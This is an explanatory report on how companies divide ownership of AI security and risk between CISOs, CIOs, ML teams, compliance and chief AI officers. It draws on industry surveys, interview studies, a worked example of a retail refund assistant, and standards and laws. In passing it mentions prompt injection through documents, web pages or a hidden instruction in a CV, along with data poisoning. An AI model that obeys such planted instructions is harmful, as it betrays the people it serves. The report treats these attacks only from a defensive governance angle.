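In summer 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry group that publishes security guidance, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals. Its *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that 53% said security teams take the lead in protecting AI. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. But dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups all had a part in decisions about deploying AI, according to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*. CISOs often shared oversight of the AI security budget with technology and business leaders.

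Acuvity, a company that sold software for securing AI, got a very different answer in the same year. It surveyed 275 executives at companies with between 500 and more than 10,000 employees. Proofpoint, a larger security company, now publishes the full results, and Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) gives the wording: "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" Respondents could pick one answer:

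- CIO or IT organisation, 29%
- Chief data officer, 17.4%
- Infrastructure or operations team, 15%
- CISO or security organisation, 14.5%
- Chief technology officer or engineering, 12.3%
- Shared responsibility, 10.1%

The gap between third place and the CISO's fourth place, which Acuvity emphasized, is only about one person out of 275 respondents. The CIO's lead is much more reliable, at roughly 80 people against 40. The report is also somewhat sloppy in labeling its chart of expected incidents "select one only", like the ownership question, even though the answers add up to about 300%. The ownership answers are probably sound, because they add up to 98%, which is what a single-choice question should produce after a few blanks or "don't knows".

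A third seller, the AI security testing company Mindgard, surveyed more than 500 security professionals at two conferences in 2025. CIO Influence's *Shadow AI Pervasive, Including in Cybersecurity Teams, Mindgard Survey Warns* reports that 39% said their organisation had no designated owner for AI risk. Respondents also named the security team (38%), data science (17%), executive leadership (16%) and legal or compliance (15%). These figures add up to 125%, so some respondents must have given more than one answer. If those who said "no owner" chose nothing else, the rest named an average of 1.4 owners each.

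| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Share naming security |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, 2026 | 514 CISOs | Primary accountability for AI governance | 7% to 26%, by company size |
| Cloud Security Alliance, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Who leads in protecting AI | 53% |
| Acuvity, 2025 | 275 executives in security, IT, risk, compliance and data | Primary responsibility for AI security | 14.5% |
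| Mindgard, 2025 | Over 500 security professionals | Who is responsible for managing AI risk | 38% |

### Why the answers disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the questions differ. Suppose the retailer's CIO chairs the committee that approves AI projects, an ML team in the online sales division built and released the refund assistant, and the security team watches its logs. A respondent at the retailer would name the CIO when asked who governs AI, the ML team when asked who deploys it, and the security team when asked who protects it. All three answers would be correct, and the differences between them wouldn't mean that the retailer was confused.

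This can't account for the gap between 53% and 14.5%, because the Cloud Security Alliance and Acuvity asked nearly the same question in the same year. Some of the gap probably comes from who answered. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals, while Acuvity's respondents also included chief data officers and executives in risk and compliance. People see their own department's work most clearly and may give it more credit than outsiders would. Splitting each survey's answers by the respondent's job would test this fairly easily.

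Reporting lines make the answers even harder to interpret. In another IANS and Artico survey, cited in CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), 64% of CISOs reported into IT, typically to the CIO or the chief technology officer, and only 11% to the chief executive. Even so, executive-level titles are now the most common kind among CISOs, according to *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026). An executive whose security team sits inside the IT department could truthfully choose either "CIO/IT Org" or "CISO/Security Org" on Acuvity's form. Those two answers total 43.5%, which is much closer to 53% but still below it, even if we generously assume that everyone who chose the CIO had a security team in mind.

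The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* explains the CIO's lead more simply, saying that CIOs usually oversee the first adoption of any technology. Proofpoint similarly suggests that CIOs take on AI security by default because they already approved the tools. If so, many of the 29% never decided that IT should secure AI, and the job stayed with whoever bought the software.

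Acuvity's respondents may also have taken "primary responsibility for AI security" to mean being in charge of AI generally. Across all three company sizes combined in the IANS survey, the CIO is accountable for AI governance at 26% of companies and the CISO at 18%. Those figures are fairly close to Acuvity's 29% and 14.5%, although IANS asked about governance and Acuvity about security. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two samples differ in several ways.

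Estimates of how many companies have nobody in charge vary just as widely, from 15% to 19% in the IANS survey to Mindgard's 39%. Acuvity's 10.1% for shared responsibility is not directly comparable, because people who share responsibility may still be accountable. A CISO should know the organisation chart, while an analyst at a conference may never have seen it, so the IANS figure is probably more accurate about formal appointments. Mindgard's figure may be the better guide to daily work, because an analyst who finds a problem with the refund assistant gets little help from an owner they have never been told about.

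Taken together, these surveys probably mean that security teams do much of the work of protecting AI, while an executive outside security usually answers for AI as a whole, except at smaller companies, where the CISO often does. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence, because every survey was run or paid for by an organisation that sells something related to the answer.

All four surveys also cover the company as a whole, and none included a question about whether each application has a risk owner. More respondents would not fill that gap. A retailer could truthfully report that its CIO is accountable for AI governance and still have nobody with the authority to decide what happens to the refund assistant when a tester breaks it.

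### Why machine learning staff leave it to others

Interview studies help explain how the work gets missed between teams. Most predate the spread of LLM applications and concern adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models themselves, such as poisoning the training data or crafting an image that a model misreads.

Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, including large corporations, small businesses, non-profits and government bodies. At each one they sought to interview both the people who built the machine learning systems and the people who secured them, though at some smaller organisations one person did both. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Engineers often assumed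 that the makers of their software frameworks and cloud services had already dealt with attacks. That assumption is reasonable for encryption, which specialists build once for everybody to use, but poor for a model's behaviour, which depends on the data and tools each company connects to it.

In *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found another obstacle, which is that the practitioners they interviewed often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats unrelated to machine learning. Someone who thinks of model security as passwords and access rights will expect the security team to handle it. The practitioners also thought about whole workflows, whereas much academic research considered models in isolation. Thinking about workflows was more useful, given how EchoLeak and the Semantic Kernel flaw worked.

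Teaching engineers about attacks may help. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that those who already knew something about machine learning security perceived the threats differently. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. A company that keeps poor logs could easily miss most attacks, conclude that nobody is interested in its models and see no reason to improve the logs.

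But knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why companies so rarely put defences into practice. The paper's title, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, comes from one of the answers. The interviews showed a lack of training and difficulty judging how large the risk was, but also that companies gave staff little motivation to work on defences and that organisational structures and goals pushed them towards other work. An engineer on the refund assistant who took a course on prompt injection would still have a manager who judged them on correctly read receipts and on-time releases.

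The last of these explanations probably matters most for ownership, because it can hold even when nobody is ignorant or careless. It also suggests that sending engineers on courses, which is cheap, will achieve less than changing what their managers reward. The study interviewed only 21 people, so it can show that these pressures exist but not how common they are.

### Why security staff hesitate

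The security staff Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had their own reasons for focusing on other threats. One organisation said its main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic by comparison. This was a defensible use of a limited budget at the time, because few criminals were attacking models and many were sending phishing emails.

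By 2025, most security teams in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had taken on responsibility for AI risk, but they worried mostly about risks they already knew. Data exposure was the top concern for 52% of respondents, compared with 16% for regulatory compliance, 12% for damage to a model's integrity and 10% for poisoned data. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of their privacy programmes and neglect threats specific to AI. Help Net Security adds that prompt injection also ranked low, and that respondents named limited expertise and trouble understanding AI risks as continuing obstacles.

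The conclusion is a little unfair to the respondents. Data exposure is a result, while data poisoning and prompt injection are methods, so a respondent worried about an attack like EchoLeak could sensibly choose "data exposure" with prompt injection in mind. The same survey's figures on confidence are harder to discount. Of the respondents, 73% were either neutral or not confident about their organisation's ability to carry out an AI security strategy.

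Security staff now have far more first-hand experience of AI than they had in 2020. Among the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents, 48% had tested AI in their own security work and another 44% planned to within a year. In Mindgard's survey, 86% said they used AI, some of them through accounts their employers had not approved. Help Net Security reports that, as a result, security teams are joining discussions about the design and testing of AI systems earlier. This experience is useful but limited. An analyst who asks a chatbot to draft detection rules learns that it makes mistakes, but gets no practice in measuring attack success rates.

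LLMs may also have narrowed the gap because anyone can write a prompt injection in plain English, whereas poisoning a training set takes some knowledge of how training works. Security testers are good at thinking of things a designer did not expect, so they can find many of the weaknesses without the ML team. They may still need help to repair those weaknesses and to decide whether a partial repair is good enough.

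In 2020, only six of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff, while 65% of the largest companies now have a head of AI security. These figures are only loosely comparable, because Kumar and colleagues spoke to organisations of many sizes about attacks on models in general, and a head of AI security who also has another leadership job may not have much time for this one. Still, it seems clear enough that more companies are now assigning people to AI security.

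There is little direct evidence of what risk and compliance staff think their share of the job is, because the interview studies concentrated on people who build or secure machine learning systems. Only 15% of Mindgard's respondents named legal or compliance as an owner, but all the respondents were security professionals. The chief data officer came second in Acuvity's survey, which may mean that some companies treat AI security as part of data management. That would put it close to the compliance staff's work without making it their responsibility.

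### What a CISO gains and loses by accepting

CISOs have mixed incentives to take on AI. *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US CISOs who oversaw all seven of the AI security functions in a pay survey were twice as likely as others to get a raise of more than 10%. The extra duties may not have caused the raises, since a company that trusts its CISO may give both. Company size also mattered more to pay than AI did.

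CISOs may be made responsible for AI risk without the authority to manage it. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that companies with no clear owner for AI risk could blame their CISOs for incidents they had no means of preventing, and cites experts who want CISOs' authority to match their accountability. Budget control is one sign of authority. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI, 81% controlled the AI security budget and 74% reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

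Deloitte, a consultancy, proposes a narrower job for the CISO: helping the company see AI risks across its departments, contain them and step in when necessary, without trying to own or prevent every one. A CISO at a healthcare company told Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise would make it very hard to do any business, and that companies should aim to notice and contain compromises quickly. This is sensible for attacks on the refund assistant, but it leaves much of the other risk unassigned. When the assistant refuses a valid claim because it misread a receipt, there may be no compromise to notice, and the CISO could reasonably say that the problem belongs to someone else.

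## How can responsibility be divided between the teams?

A company can decide in advance who deals with a wrongly refused claim, a stolen refund or a risky prompt. It can divide this work in at least five ways, and companies often mix them. Each arrangement would, for example, require different people to approve the ML team's new prompt for crumpled receipts, which is due out on Thursday.

### Security in charge

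In a security-led design, the ML team sends the new prompt to the security team, which tests it and approves or refuses it. The CISO signs for any remaining risk, and the head of online retail hears about it afterwards. The figures from Hinton suggest that small companies are the most likely to work this way.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, began with something similar. In a security policy described by Cooper (2023) in *GSA Issues Interim Rule for Controlled Access to Generative AI*, GSA told its staff and contractors to limit their use of LLM tools from the agency's network and equipment because it was worried about leaks of government information. A security team can write and enforce this kind of rule quickly because it already controls the network, but controlling access doesn't show whether an AI system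 gives good answers. GSA later replaced the policy with a broader AI directive, according to an early version of its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*.

IANS argues that the CISO should own AI because security leaders combine technical depth, experience of managing risk and a view across departments. That describes a good CISO fairly well, but it leaves out the CISO's incentive to block too much.

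This design also leaves the security team's own work unchecked. Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, described a company where thousands of employees could query an AI agent and get information they were not meant to see, including financial models and internal messages. The security team had caused this with a configuration mistake, according to ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*.

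### A central AI office

In the second design, a chief AI officer runs an office that keeps a list of the company's AI systems and reviews each one. GSA moved to this arrangement. Under its *AI compliance plan* (2025), an AI Safety Team examined how each proposed use could affect people's safety or rights and sent a recommendation to a governance board, which made the final decision. By September, the agency's deputy head chaired the board, the chief AI officer was co-chair, and the CISO held one of the other 20 seats (GSA, *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, 2025). A later GSA directive made the chief AI officer chair of both the team and the board, and GSA revised that directive in March to match newer federal rules (GSA, 2026).

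The main benefit is a fairly complete list of AI systems. Every year, GSA's chief AI officer asks all offices to report those they use or plan to use, and also looks for AI in security authorisations and software requests. A retailer that did the same might discover a second refund assistant that another department had bought without telling anyone.

A central office handles small changes less well. GSA's reviewers assess uses of AI, and offices update their entries when a system gains capabilities or otherwise changes. The retailer's office would probably approve the refund assistant once, and Thursday's prompt might never reach it, in which case the ML team would make the decision by default.

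The chief AI officer may also have a conflict of interest, because someone who is accountable for AI adoption and also accepts risks has a reason to accept too many. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires US agencies to appoint a chief AI officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". An accompanying fact sheet, which MeriTalk quotes, calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". The *Instrument of Appointment Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, makes the holder "accountable for driving adoption".

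The Australian government tries to avoid this by separating the two jobs. The Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS* asks agencies, "where possible", to choose a chief AI officer who is not also the official accountable for responsible use. This may often not be possible, since iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025) found that some people could end up in both posts. Agencies filled the chief AI officer post quickly, and 104 of 106 had one by 1 July 2026, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026).

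*Who Owns AI Risk*, from the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, instead keeps both jobs with the chief AI officer but adds clear authority to say no, even when that reduces adoption. This authority would help, though an officer judged by the number of new AI projects may seldom want to use it.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work into three lines. The first line is the managers who build and run a product and own its risks. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who write rules, give expert help and challenge the managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board.

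*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how companies that develop AI could use the three lines model. At the retailer, the product manager for the refund assistant would approve Thursday's prompt under rules set by compliance. A compliance officer who objected could take the matter to the chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Some months later, an auditor would check whether a sample of prompt changes had followed the rules.

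The security team doesn't fit neatly into any one line, because it runs some controls and reviews other people's. Schuett places legal staff who make decisions with the managers and those who only advise with the challengers, and the same test should work here. By this test, the security engineers who set the refund tool's permissions are in the first line, so the retailer needs somebody else to question their settings.

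The model is popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in which 75% said their organisation followed it, although the survey left out anyone who had not heard of it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted it, and the figure was 96% in finance. Schuett found no sign in 2022 that AI labs or the biggest technology companies had adopted it.

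There is much less evidence that the model works. Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence was a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey covered only internal audit, and it measured impressions. Past scandals at companies that used the model are slight evidence against it, but those companies may have applied it badly.

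Several of the criticisms that Schuett collects would apply to the refund assistant. Managers whose bonuses depend on sales may neglect risk, and compliance staff may lack the skill to challenge them. If the ML team reports that only 0.1% of attacks succeed, a compliance officer may not know to ask how many attempts an attacker gets. Compliance staff also tend to see only what the managers choose to show them. Another common objection, which Schuett quotes from Davies and Zhivitskaya, is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

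Schuett accepts these criticisms but doesn't think they invalidate the model, and expects its value to depend mostly on how a company applies it. This seems reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, since its supporters can always blame a failure on poor application.

### A committee and a named owner

A committee from security, ML, compliance and the business can set the rules, with a named person for each system who makes decisions within them. Suppose the head of online retail owns the refund assistant, and the committee allows the release of any new prompt that passes a fixed set of accuracy and attack tests. The ML team releases a prompt once it passes. If it fails, the owner can have it fixed or ask the committee for an exception.

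Australian government agencies have to name owners in this way. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, every AI use that the national policy covers needs an "accountable use case owner", who must assess its impact, monitor it and repeat the assessment when necessary. A register records the owner's name and email address, so an analyst who finds a problem can look up whom to contact. It also records the risk ratings before and after controls, and the date of the last assessment. Agencies send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

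The standard leaves two gaps. First, the register's required fields don't include who may switch a system off. Second, the standard encourages agencies to consider splitting the owner's role between business and technology staff. The Digital Transformation Agency does something like this by pairing the owner of each computer system with an executive sponsor for each AI use. Such a pair could work well, but if they disagree, for instance about raising the refund limit, somebody above them has to decide.

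Committees are also slow. An ML team that releases two or three times a week makes 26 to 39 changes a quarter, so a committee that meets quarterly can't look at each one and has to write rules that the owner can apply alone.

A committee may also avoid making any decisions, which the named owner is meant to prevent. *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* (Minard and Mellendorf, 2026), an article for the consultancy Crowe, quotes a participant in a webinar for financial services leaders who said their company had an AI committee, "but no one wants to sign off on risk".

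### Specialists inside product teams

The last design puts a security or AI risk specialist in the team that builds the refund assistant. The specialist reads the new prompt on Tuesday, tests it with attacks on Wednesday and agrees to its release on Thursday. The prompt doesn't wait in a review queue, and the specialist soon learns what the assistant's normal tool calls look like.

Published examples of this arrangement for AI are hard to find. The closest is Minard and Mellendorf's recommendation that companies appoint "AI stewards" in business units, with the power to approve uses and enforce limits, and day-to-day responsibility for the results.

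The design puts the specialist's independence at risk. One criticism in Schuett is that risk staff who work too closely with profit-seekers come to share their attitudes, and an embedded specialist works as closely with them as possible. Having the specialist report to the CISO would probably help, because the product manager would not decide their pay. Cost is also a problem, because a retailer with a dozen AI products needs a dozen specialists or has to share them between products. And if each specialist works alone, one may discover an attack that the others don't know about.

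### Eight duties for the refund assistant

The table below shows one way to divide the work, assuming the retailer has chosen a committee and a named owner. Another company would need to adapt it. Each duty has one person who answers for it.

| Duty | Who does it | Who answers for it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | DevOps | CISO | ML team, compliance |
| Model choice | ML team | Head of ML | Security, compliance, head of online retail |
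| Prompt changes | ML team | Head of ML | Customer service, plus security if the prompt fails the agreed tests |
| Tool permissions | DevOps | CISO | ML team, head of online retail |
| Release approval | DevOps collects the test results | Head of online retail | Security, ML team, compliance |
| Monitoring | Security for attacks, ML team for errors | Head of online retail | Customer service, compliance |
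| Incident response | Security, with DevOps and the ML team | CISO | Head of online retail, compliance |
| Risk acceptance | Compliance drafts the record | Head of online retail | CISO, head of ML, compliance |

In this scheme, release approval covers new versions of the whole application, such as one with a new model or tool. A prompt that passes the agreed tests does not need separate approval.

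Monitoring is the task in the table most likely to go wrong. An odd refund decision may be the first sign of either a fake receipt or a genuine one that the AI misread, and each team may assume that the other is looking into it. The head of online retail therefore needs to receive both teams' reports.

Other sources divide some of these responsibilities differently. *Who Owns AI Risk*, by Reco, which sells AI security software, also makes the CISO responsible for data exposure and access, but it makes the chief financial officer responsible for systems that can spend money on the company's behalf. With refunds capped at £200, it seems reasonable to leave that responsibility with the head of online retail. If the assistant could pay out thousands, the chief financial officer should probably set the cap. Minard and Mellendorf make the business unit responsible for the model's performance, while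 here the head of ML is responsible for choosing the model and the head of online retail for releasing it. If the ML team picked a cheap model that read receipts badly, Minard and Mellendorf would hold the retail side responsible for a choice it may not have understood.

The table also has no column for stopping the system. Minard and Mellendorf, like Deloitte, want companies to decide in advance who can pause an AI system and under what conditions. At the retailer, the security analyst on duty could switch off automatic payment if refunds in any hour passed a set total. Every claim would then go to a member of staff, so customers would wait longer but could still get their money. An ML engineer could restore the previous prompt at any time. Only the head of online retail could switch automatic payment back on. Minard and Mellendorf warn against giving everyone the power to pause a system,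 since governance would then become "the ultimate blocker".

### Two cells that cause arguments

Teams tend to clash over whom the ML team must consult about prompt changes, because several groups want a say, and over who is accountable for accepting risks, because nobody wants to be. The five designs for dividing responsibility lead to different results.

| Design | Does security have a say before a new prompt goes out? | Who signs for the refund fraud that remains? |
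|---|---|---|
| Security-led | Yes, on every prompt | CISO |
| Central AI office | Only if the office treats the prompt as a significant change | Chief AI officer or the governance board |
| Three lines | It can object, but the product manager decides | Executive in charge of the product |
| Committee and named owner | Only if the prompt fails the agreed tests | Head of online retail |
| Embedded specialists | Yes, through the specialist in the team | Head of the business unit, on the specialist's advice |

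For prompts, the main trade-off is between delay and the chance of missing a problem. An agreed set of tests is a decent compromise, as long as the security team keeps adding new attacks to it. Otherwise, the ML team will gradually learn to write prompts that pass the tests but are no safer.

The person who signs off on accepting a risk should ideally bear the cost of fraud and benefit from quick refunds. The head of online retail does both, whereas a CISO gets little credit for quick refunds and a chief AI officer doesn't lose money to fraud. But the head of online retail doesn't bear the cost to honest customers whose claims the assistant refuses, so compliance has to be in the last column.

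People are also more willing to sign off on a risk when they know how much they could lose. If the payment tool has no cap in its code, nobody can say how large a loss the signer is accepting. A retailer that can't find anyone to accept the risk may do better to restrict the tool's permissions first and then ask again.

### One executive or many owners?

Consultants disagree about whether a company should have a single owner for AI risk, apart from any legal duty to name one. Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, argues that "there needs to be a responsible executive" in every organisation. Whelan told Alspach (2026), in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, that companies usually discuss security later than they discuss how to speed up the business with AI, and that the delay opens gaps for attackers. A single executive with the board's support could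 bring the two discussions together. Whelan accepts that this could be the CISO or someone else, and that the job may feel like a struggle because it means asking colleagues to slow down.

Minard and Mellendorf want companies to give each category of risk, such as privacy, fairness or security, its own accountable person, and to assign the handoffs between teams explicitly. They call the search for one owner "the problem". In their example, customer service deploys a chatbot, data scientists train it, engineers monitor it and compliance governs it. When it fails, they argue, the cause is usually a handoff that everyone assumed was someone else's responsibility. Naming one executive as the owner doesn't fix the handoff, and may make things worse if it persuades people that the problem is under control.

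Minard and Mellendorf's proposal for sharing responsibility includes named people, gates before each release and a working group with the power to pull a system from production. CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* gives the standard objection to sharing, which is that no one owns a risk that is assigned to everyone. Cherry Bekaert adds that a board may lose confidence if it has to gather four executives to get one answer. These are good objections to vague sharing, which Minard and Mellendorf also reject.

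The two proposals partly address different problems. Whelan wants somebody to tell the board how much AI risk the company is taking. Minard and Mellendorf want the refund assistant's errors to reach someone who can fix them. A company could easily do both, and neither would replace the other. Accenture and Crowe both sell advice on the subject, and neither offers data on whether its arrangement leads to fewer failures.

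Dividing ownership by category of risk causes conflict when reducing one risk increases another. Suppose a stricter filter on the refund assistant would stop most injections but also reject 2% of honest claims. With 10,000 claims a month, that is about 200 customers. The person accountable for security wants the filter, the person accountable for fairness doesn't, and both have a legitimate claim to decide. Minard and Mellendorf's scheme therefore needs to name at least one more person for each system, who has authority over all of it. That person doesn't have to be a single executive for the whole company, who might know very little about refund receipts.

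Deloitte takes roughly this middle position. It proposes a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI, with one person accountable for the result. Schuett similarly advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between executives, because doing so can dilute it.

### Accountability without authority

Another objection to a single owner is the scapegoat problem that TechTarget raised, in which a company may pick the CISO but provide no power to go with the job. Marshall Erwin, the CISO of Fastly, which sells internet delivery and security services, makes a similar argument in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026). In Fastly's own survey, 73% of organisations say the CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach. IT operations staff help manage incidents at 69% of organisations, and cybersecurity teams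 at 64%. If the figures cover the same organisations, at least 9% of them hold the CISO accountable for incidents that the cybersecurity team doesn't help to manage.

These figures concern breaches in general. For AI in particular, Erwin reports that half of "AI-first" organisations lack clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of others. Erwin also reports that 44% of AI-first organisations had AI directly exploited in their most recent incident, compared with 6% of others. Erwin presents this as a reason to care about governance, but it is weak support because a company that uses AI everywhere gives attackers more AI to exploit, however well it assigns responsibility.

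Erwin thinks CISOs should answer for decisions within their remit. But after an incident, a board should also ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with the risk, and who accepted the risk if the company put off the work. In Fastly's survey, 94% of organisations were changing their policies on CISO liability. Erwin considers legal protection reasonable but points out that it doesn't repair any systems.

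Whelan would reply that the executive should have real power, backed by the board. For the refund assistant, the narrower job that Deloitte proposes for CISOs seems better, because a CISO with enough power to decide how the company treats customers' claims would in effect be running part of online retail.

It can also be reasonable to hold people responsible for things they don't control. Chief executives, for example, answer for products they have never worked on. A CISO needs only a budget, the right to stop payments in an emergency, and a written record of who accepted each risk. If the head of online retail signed off in March on leaving a weakness open, it is much harder to blame the CISO for it in June.

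### Do clear owners make companies safer?

IANS and Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. The CISOs scored the AI risk they face now on a ten-point scale. The average was 7.8 where the AI security programme was immature and 3.7 where it was mature (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*).

The survey also compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic.

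| CISO's answer | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI governance is clearly defined | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

The link between clear ownership and optimism is probably real. If the 113 CISOs were a random sample and split evenly between the two groups, the true gap is plausibly between 17 and 51 points.

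The cause is much harder to identify. The same person rated the company's governance and its prospects, so someone in a good mood may have scored both generously. The five gaps in the table all fall between 31 and 34 points, although the questions have little in common. One would expect this if a general factor, such as a CISO's temperament or a company's wealth, influenced every answer. IANS may also have published only the largest gaps, which would make them look more alike. Temperament alone may not explain the gaps, though. A naturally cheerful CISO should be cheerful about both current and future AI risk, but Nick Kakolowski of IANS told Lagonsin that CISOs' feelings about current risk had little bearing on their confidence about the future.

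The rating of 3.7 has similar problems. Good programmes may reduce risk, but companies that face little risk may also find it easier to build programmes that look mature. Many of the ratings may be based on little testing, since 71% of organisations had not tested their AI systems at all, according to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*. A CISO who had never attacked the refund assistant could honestly rate its risk at 3. The survey also didn't compare the ratings with later incidents, so it doesn't show whether the confident companies went on to have fewer.

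Another survey has the same weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor* reports that 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies were early adopters of AI agents, compared with 12% of those still writing their policies. The policies may have given organisations the confidence to adopt agents, or eager adopters may have needed policies sooner, but early adoption is not evidence of safety in either case.

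Better evidence would come from comparing companies' incidents, or independent test results, before and after each company named an owner. Companies that hadn't yet named one could serve as the comparison group. Until such a study is done, a company can at least measure its own arrangement. Deloitte suggests rehearsing events such as a prompt injection attack, and recording the share of AI agents that have an owner and the time it takes to revoke an agent's access. The retailer could report a fake fraud attack on a Saturday night and time how long someone takes to switch off automatic refunds.

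## What do laws and standards require?

Laws and standards on AI and security call for companies to name the people responsible, test their systems and act on what the tests find. No law requires an exercise as specific as a retailer practising switching off its refund assistant on a Saturday night. Few of the laws and standards specify which team should do the work, so a company could usually comply using any of the five designs for dividing responsibility.

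### Naming the responsible people

The best-known voluntary framework for AI risk, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under Govern, an organisation documents roles and lines of communication so that they are clear to everyone involved, and its executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from AI. A chief executive could do all this without naming an owner for the refund assistant. The Manage function more specifically calls for companies to assign responsibility for deactivating a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use, which is the power that RACI charts leave out.

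NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In July 2025, the White House told the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This will probably change the part of the Govern function that deals with workforce diversity, but there is no obvious reason to change the parts on roles.

NIST is also writing a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November 2026 it was still reviewing comments, so companies have no final version to follow. In September, President Trump ordered federal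 agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", short for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The project page is therefore now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, but the new name doesn't mean that the profile covers a more advanced technology.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. Top management must assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles, and one of the standard's controls has the company define its AI roles to suit its own needs. Management must also approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept any risks that remain. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that the retailer has assigned roles, but not that the assignments are sensible.

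ETSI, a European standards body, treats roles in the most detail. It published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and issued a European standard with the same title, EN 304 223, that December. The specification has 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones covering a system's life from design to disposal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European standard covers risks specific to AI, including injections that arrive through documents or web pages, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

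ETSI gives duties to organisations in three roles: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who run it; and data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The retailer holds all three because it builds the refund assistant, runs it and controls the order records. It could divide the roles among its teams, with the ML team as developer and DevOps as operator, but ETSI doesn't require this.

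An ETSI rule requires a developer that finds a security threat it cannot resolve to tell the system operator, who must then tell the users. The rule suits prompt injection unusually well because it covers threats the developer cannot fix, while most security rules are written as though every weakness has a fix. Within a single company, it only helps if the ML team passes the warning to the people who set the refund tool's permissions.

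### Responsibilities under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A refund assistant is probably not on the list. If it serves EU customers, its provider must still make sure they know they are dealing with an AI, under transparency rules that apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

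Suppose the retailer also has shops in Ireland and uses an LLM to rank job applicants there. This system would be high-risk. A candidate could also attack it by hiding an instruction in a CV, as David C described.

The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as the CV ranker, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

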